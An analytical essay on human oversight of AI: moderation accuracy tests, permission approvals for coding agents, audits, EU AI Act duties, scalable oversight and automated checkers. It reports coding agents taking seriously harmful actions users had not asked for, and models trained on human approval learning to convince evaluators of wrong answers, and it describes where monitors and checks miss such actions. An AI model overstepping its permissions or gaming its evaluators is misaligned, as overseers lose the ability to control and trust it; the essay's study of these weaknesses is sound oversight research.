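To find out how much harmful content remains, or how often a model is wrong, someone has to review a sample of posts and decide which ones break the rules. Meta tests each new model against the decisions of its "most experienced reviewers". Heise reports that Meta's models also learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. So besides deciding what to do with each post, the reviewers Meta is replacing produced examples that the models learn from, and some became the experts whose decisions are used to test the models.

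Facebook saw some of this in 2020, when it too sent reviewers home. The number of posts about suicide and self-injury it acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to about 900,000 in the second. Facebook explained that people reviewed these posts and helped improve the software that found similar ones. With fewer people reviewing posts, the software had fewer new examples to match. Language models need fewer examples than that software did, but they still need someone to notice when a harmless phrase has become a coded insult.

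An answer key can also flatter a model that learned from the people who wrote it. Suppose that ordinary reviewers and a model each wrongly decide 10% of posts, and that the experts who write the key are wrong about 5%. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the experts', the reviewers disagree with the key on this share of posts:

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14%

Suppose the model has learned to repeat all of the experts' mistakes. It is still wrong about 10% of posts, but half of those errors match the answer key, so it disagrees with the key on only 5%. It would appear to make 64% fewer mistakes than the reviewers, although both are wrong equally often. This is an extreme case, and reviewers trained by the same experts would share some of those mistakes too. The test can also understate the model's accuracy, because answers that are right where the experts are wrong count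 as mistakes.

Even an honestly compiled answer key omits disagreement if it records only the majority view. Gordon and colleagues (2021) examined software for detecting abusive comments that had scored 0.95 on a standard test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they compared its output with individual people's judgements instead of the majority's, the score fell to 0.73.

A company could define the right answer as whatever the model decides, but then the model's error rate would be zero by definition. A better argument for relying on models is that they may apply a written policy more consistently than thousands of tired contractors. Consistency helps users learn what the rules mean in practice. But a model can be consistently wrong, and one misreading then affects every similar post, as one software fault can affect every car in a driverless fleet.

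Maintaining a reliable set of expert-checked decisions takes far fewer people than reviewing every flagged post. Suppose reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts and a model is wrong about 8.7%, or 13% fewer errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need experts to check about 8,000 of the reviewers' decisions and 8,000 of the model's. At five minutes a decision, that is roughly 1,300 hours, or less than a year's work for one person. Repeating the test for ten rules in each of 50 languages would take about 400 people working for a year, compared with Facebook's roughly 15,000 reviewers in 2020.

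The company would have to repeat at least some of this work whenever it changed the rules or the model. Meta recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Meta says it will strengthen its specialised internal team, which is the right remedy if that team covers enough languages and keeps enough experienced people. However, the staff who spoke to the Guardian described teams disappearing.

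A company that automates the review of ordinary posts also risks leaving its future experts untrained, because most people learn to judge difficult posts by first judging thousands of ordinary ones. TikTok cut a London team that mainly checked the work of outsourced moderators and trained them, but also did some moderation itself, according to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*. Foxglove supports four of the team's members in a lawsuit against TikTok, so this is one side's account. TikTok created similar jobs that involve more AI work, and may have kept some of the team's expertise.

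### What appeals, audits and EU reports can replace

Appeals add new human judgements, but only about posts whose authors object. In the YouTube case, successful appeals amounted to about 1.4% of all removals from April to June 2020. Roughly half of the contested removals were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the uncontested ones were, so the true error rate was at least about 1.4% and possibly much higher. People whose harmful posts stay up have no reason to appeal, so the company learns of those mistakes only if another user reports the post.

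Appeals are also a much weaker check if a model decides them. A model trained on the same past decisions as the first one may well repeat its mistake, and its verdict adds no new human judgement to learn from. Meta went back to human reviewers when the stakes were highest. Its filing to Brazil's electoral court listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could not offer that to billions of users, but it could give a random sample of removals the same review and publish the results.

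The European Union's Digital Services Act makes large platforms disclose more than Meta or TikTok has volunteered. These platforms must report indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and they may not decide users' complaints by automated means alone. The staffing figures can show outsiders where platforms lack human expertise. The reliability of the accuracy figures depends on how companies calculate them. A company that calculated its error rate from successful appeals, for example, could lower it by making appeals harder. The reports also do little for speakers of languages that are not official in the EU, such as Burmese and Amharic.

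The Act also requires an independent audit every year. An auditor can check whether a company chose its test posts fairly and counted the mistakes correctly, but would need people who can judge the posts to check the answers. Europe's out-of-court dispute bodies already have such people because they review platforms' decisions at users' request. Their rulings do not bind the platforms, but they provide judgements from outside the company. However, as with all appeals, these bodies see only the cases users bring.

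A random sample of everything users see would avoid that weakness. Meta has long had people label such a sample, including posts that no software flagged, to estimate how common some kinds of harmful content are. To test the models properly, at least two trained people would need to judge each post without seeing the model's decision or each other's. The company would also have to publish how often these reviewers disagreed, because when they split evenly on a post, there is no agreed right answer and the test should not count either decision by the model as a mistake.

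## What AI oversight schemes assume about the people in them

Trained people can oversee an AI system by judging a random sample of posts. Companies and regulators also rely on people to stop a system, approve its actions one at a time, review its finished work, or judge that work with help from another AI. Each scheme assumes something different about the person's skill, attention and time.

| What the person does | Subject skill | Attention | Time | Fault that threatens it most |
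|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the system | Little | Constant, unless an alarm calls the person | Seconds | Out-of-the-loop problem |
| Approves actions one by one | Moderate | Renewed for every request | Seconds, many times a day | Automation complacency |
| Reviews finished work | Nearly as much as doing the work | Sustained | Minutes to hours | Deskilling |
| Judges work with AI help | Enough to weigh competing arguments | Close | Minutes to hours | Automation bias |
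| Audits a sample | Expert | Close, but in planned sessions | As long as each case needs | Never-skilling |

These ratings are rough, and one job can combine several of the schemes.

### Stopping, reviewing and auditing

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the AI models running in the company's research and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts their output if the system itself goes down. Other safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, include sealed test environments, software that blocks some actions, and monitoring.

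Someone who stops a model doesn't need to understand its work, but does need to know that something is wrong. The 35 seconds start only when that person has decided to intervene. OpenAI pairs the system with software that monitors for misbehaviour, so staff can respond to alerts instead of watching all the time. A fast stop is little help if the software misses a problem. The scheme suits research, where a needless halt wastes some computing time, but is less suited to a hospital or a power grid, where stopping can do harm.

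Reviewing finished work requires far more skill. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. An omission is especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know what a good contract would contain.

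An auditor needs at least as much skill but can work slowly, and an organisation needs only a few auditors. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar layer of "systemic" oversight, in which people study a system's performance over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. This can prevent future errors but comes too late for the ones already made. Auditing also works poorly for rare errors. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no serious mistake. If the system made a serious mistake in 1% of decisions, the chance of this happening would be:

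0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

So the audit gives fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The auditor would have to check about 30,000 decisions to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. An audit can therefore show whether a bank's software often misjudges loan applications, but not whether an AI system will one day do something catastrophic.

### How developers supervise coding agents

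The best data on approving actions one by one come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. A command might list some files or delete a company's database, so agents often ask the developer for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

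Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command, though plans may also contain more to object to. Many users have reduced the number of requests they see. About half of command-line users have approved whole classes of commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

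To find out how often people approve something dangerous, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. The published figures imply the following counts:

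| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. Requiring both to approve each command would have cut the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers never saw the check's verdicts, so automation bias can't explain why they tended to miss the same commands. Those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

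Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People don't lose a skill that quickly, so this looks like complacency or fatigue. Each session contained only one dangerous command, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Anthropic sells the agent and gains if customers can leave it running, so it has an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. The experiment strongly supports the claim that routine approval catches little, but it is weak evidence about what a careful developer could do. Anthropic itself wrote in the earlier article that the automated check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

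Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

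In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an unusual case after a long time without approving any actions, much like the leftover job that Bainbridge described.

The check also moves some human work to a later stage. Anthropic reports that its business users who adopted the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. If people still review every change but have no more time for it, each change gets a fifth less attention. Those reviewers need to find errors in code, which was the skill that suffered most when engineers learned with an AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

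### Whether supervising AI wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues go further. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision needs.

Someone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal while checking whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. As people hand over more of the work, they practise less and understand less of what they approve, which makes them rely on shortcuts even more.

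Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also affect the AI, because developers often train models on people's ratings or approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward those qualities, and the next model's work will be harder to review properly.

The evidence on attention is good, and Anthropic's experiment strengthens it. The evidence that supervising AI erodes skill is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of people writing essays, which found weaker brain connectivity among those who used a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues treat this study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. They also describe a survey of 319 office workers, in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. That is a correlation, and people may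 think less critically about tasks that AI does well. None of this work tested whether people got worse at catching an agent's errors after months of supervising one, so Mitchell and colleagues are extrapolating from other tasks.

Their feedback loop is also a prediction, with some support from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval. The models became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without getting better at the tasks, and evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. But those evaluators were short of time, not impaired by long use of AI, so the experiment supports the claim about training but doesn't show whether supervisors deteriorate.

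Not all of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals depend on the stronger claim. Besides friction, job rotation and practice, they suggest grouping an agent's actions so that a person reviews a complete piece of work, which fits the finding that users question plans more than single commands. They would have employers watch for signs of failing attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They would also plant errors in the agent's output and give people who miss them a break or retraining. Reviewers would not benefit from approving the work or have targets that reward speed.

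Tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to score well without reviewing carefully. If an employer measures time spent on each page, a reviewer can leave a page open while doing something else. Tests with planted errors are harder to pass without looking, and they can detect lapses in attention that the reviewer hasn't noticed.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. Some already have, by letting agents act without asking for approval, though this hardly helps oversight.

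### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that build these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

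When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. They must also monitor the systems and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

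These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed key parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

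The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. AI Campus, a German learning platform that welcomed the change, explains in *EU AI Act* (2026) that employers don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

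Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explains how an overseer should stay competent. They don't require a minimum amount of recent practice, as American rules do for reactor operators, or a test with the machine switched off, and they don't limit how many cases a person may review in an hour. A European company could appoint an expert overseer in 2028 and never test that person again without breaking any explicit rule in the two articles. A court might decide that someone who had lost the skill no longer had the "necessary competence", but somebody would have to measure that person's skill first.

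The duty to make people aware of automation bias has a similar gap, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that such a duty is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer or whether the employer punishes slow work.

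Regulators also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* addresses this problem. An inspector with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has the authority to press it. To find out whether the overseers catch errors, someone has to test them in each workplace, and again whenever the system or the staff change.

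The delay gives regulators time to close some of these gaps. According to the amending law, technical standards for high-risk systems are late, and the bodies writing them could still ask deployers to measure how many planted errors their overseers catch. The World Economic Forum article similarly argues that the law should require both a demonstrated ability to override a system and regular practice without it.

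### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies call for, and argued that oversight rules can do more harm than good.

Green argues that the rules then make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the official gets blamed, while the managers who bought the algorithm and the company that built it escape much of the blame. Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then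 have to approve the plan.

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but think better rules could work. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that understanding, and the right intentions. Laux (2023) proposed designing oversight on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad motives, for example by having several people decide together and letting others review what they did. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which comes close to Green's demand for evidence.

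Whether a weak oversight rule does harm depends on what would happen without it. If an agency would otherwise abandon a bad algorithm, the rule does harm by giving the agency an excuse to use it. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, a weak reviewer may be better than none, since even the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about one dangerous command in seven. But reviewers can also overturn good decisions, as many did in the pooled experiments on people working with AI. Green's survey of policies doesn't show which situation is more common. His demand for evidence before adoption makes sense in all of them, though testing every minor system would be expensive.

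### Helping people judge work beyond their ability

Some AI work is already too difficult for the people who review it. Researchers on "scalable oversight" try to help people judge such work reliably, often by using AI as the helper. Bowman and colleagues (2022) tested an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a method called sandwiching. It works as follows:

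1. Researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. Ordinary people try to reach the right answers by questioning the model, knowing that it is unreliable.
3. The researchers compare these answers with the experts', which the participants have not seen.

The tasks were exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. People who could chat with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it. In the pooled experiments, by contrast, a person and a model together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Participants in this study could ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions, whereas many of the pooled experiments gave people only a recommendation to accept or reject.

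In later experiments, advisers argued with each other. Michael and colleagues (2023) had two people who had read a story defend different answers to a question about it, while a judge who had not read it decided between them. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any debate. In both experiments, judges could trust that quotations from the story were genuine. Debate may help judges less when they cannot check any of the facts, as in a dispute over whether a complex program is safe.

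McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer bugs that did not exist, so their main contribution was to filter out the model's false claims.

Some of the newest results are less encouraging. In the 2026 study of AI safety questions by Shi and colleagues, panels who saw AI-suggested answers did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong. Whether help improves people's judgment of AI therefore seems to depend on its form. Arguments and criticisms give people something to examine, while a list of suggested answers makes it easy to pick one without thinking.

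All these experiments treat the person's skill as fixed. Researchers recruit people, vary the help they get and measure their performance over a short period. Nobody has followed judges for a year to see whether hearing good arguments sharpens their judgment or leads them to stop thinking for themselves. Sandwiching also needs experts to supply the right answers, and today's experts mostly learned their subjects without AI. If never-skilling leaves fewer experts, researchers will find it harder to tell whether any of these methods still works.

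### Letting AI do the checking

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a simpler solution may be to let AI check AI while people set the standards. An automated check works at the same speed as the agent, does not get tired, and is easier to improve than a large group of reviewers. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check in Claude Code, Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and its miss rate on the company's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

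People write the standards for this check. The default version has more than 20 rules against actions such as irreversibly destroying data or sending private information outside the company, and a list of exceptions. Users can add their own rules and specify which systems the agent may trust. Setting standards this way takes people much less time than approving every command.

An AI checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both come from the same company, and it may also be weaker than that system. Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four oversight games against stronger models. When the stronger model was able to win about ten of every eleven ordinary contests, the overseer succeeded about half the time in a debate game and only about a tenth of the time in some others. These rates may not carry over to real work, but they are a reason to retest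 a checker whenever the system it checks improves.

Setting standards also takes more human skill than it may seem, because someone has to know the work well enough to foresee which actions would be disastrous and which only look alarming. For example, a rule against deleting files would stop an agent from doing routine cleanup, but allowing all deletions could let it destroy a company's records.

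People also have to find examples of what the check gets wrong. In its earlier article, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had found these cases because an employee refused the action or because it was flagged afterwards. If employees are no longer asked to approve actions, Anthropic will get fewer examples from refusals. A company that moderates content has the same problem when it dismisses the reviewers whose decisions it used to train its models.

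In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as risky but wrongly classed it as approved by the user, for example because the user had asked for something vaguer or had approved a similar action before. Only the user knows for certain what they meant. A better model could infer this more accurately or prompt the user more often, but it would still need an answer from someone who understood the consequences.

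A company can set standards with only a few people, so it can afford to pay them well and keep them in practice. They could spend part of each week doing the work without AI and part of it judging random samples of what the check allowed and blocked. But if the check failed, they would be too few to approve every command, and the company would have to stop the agent or face the kind of outage in Gan and Gan's model.
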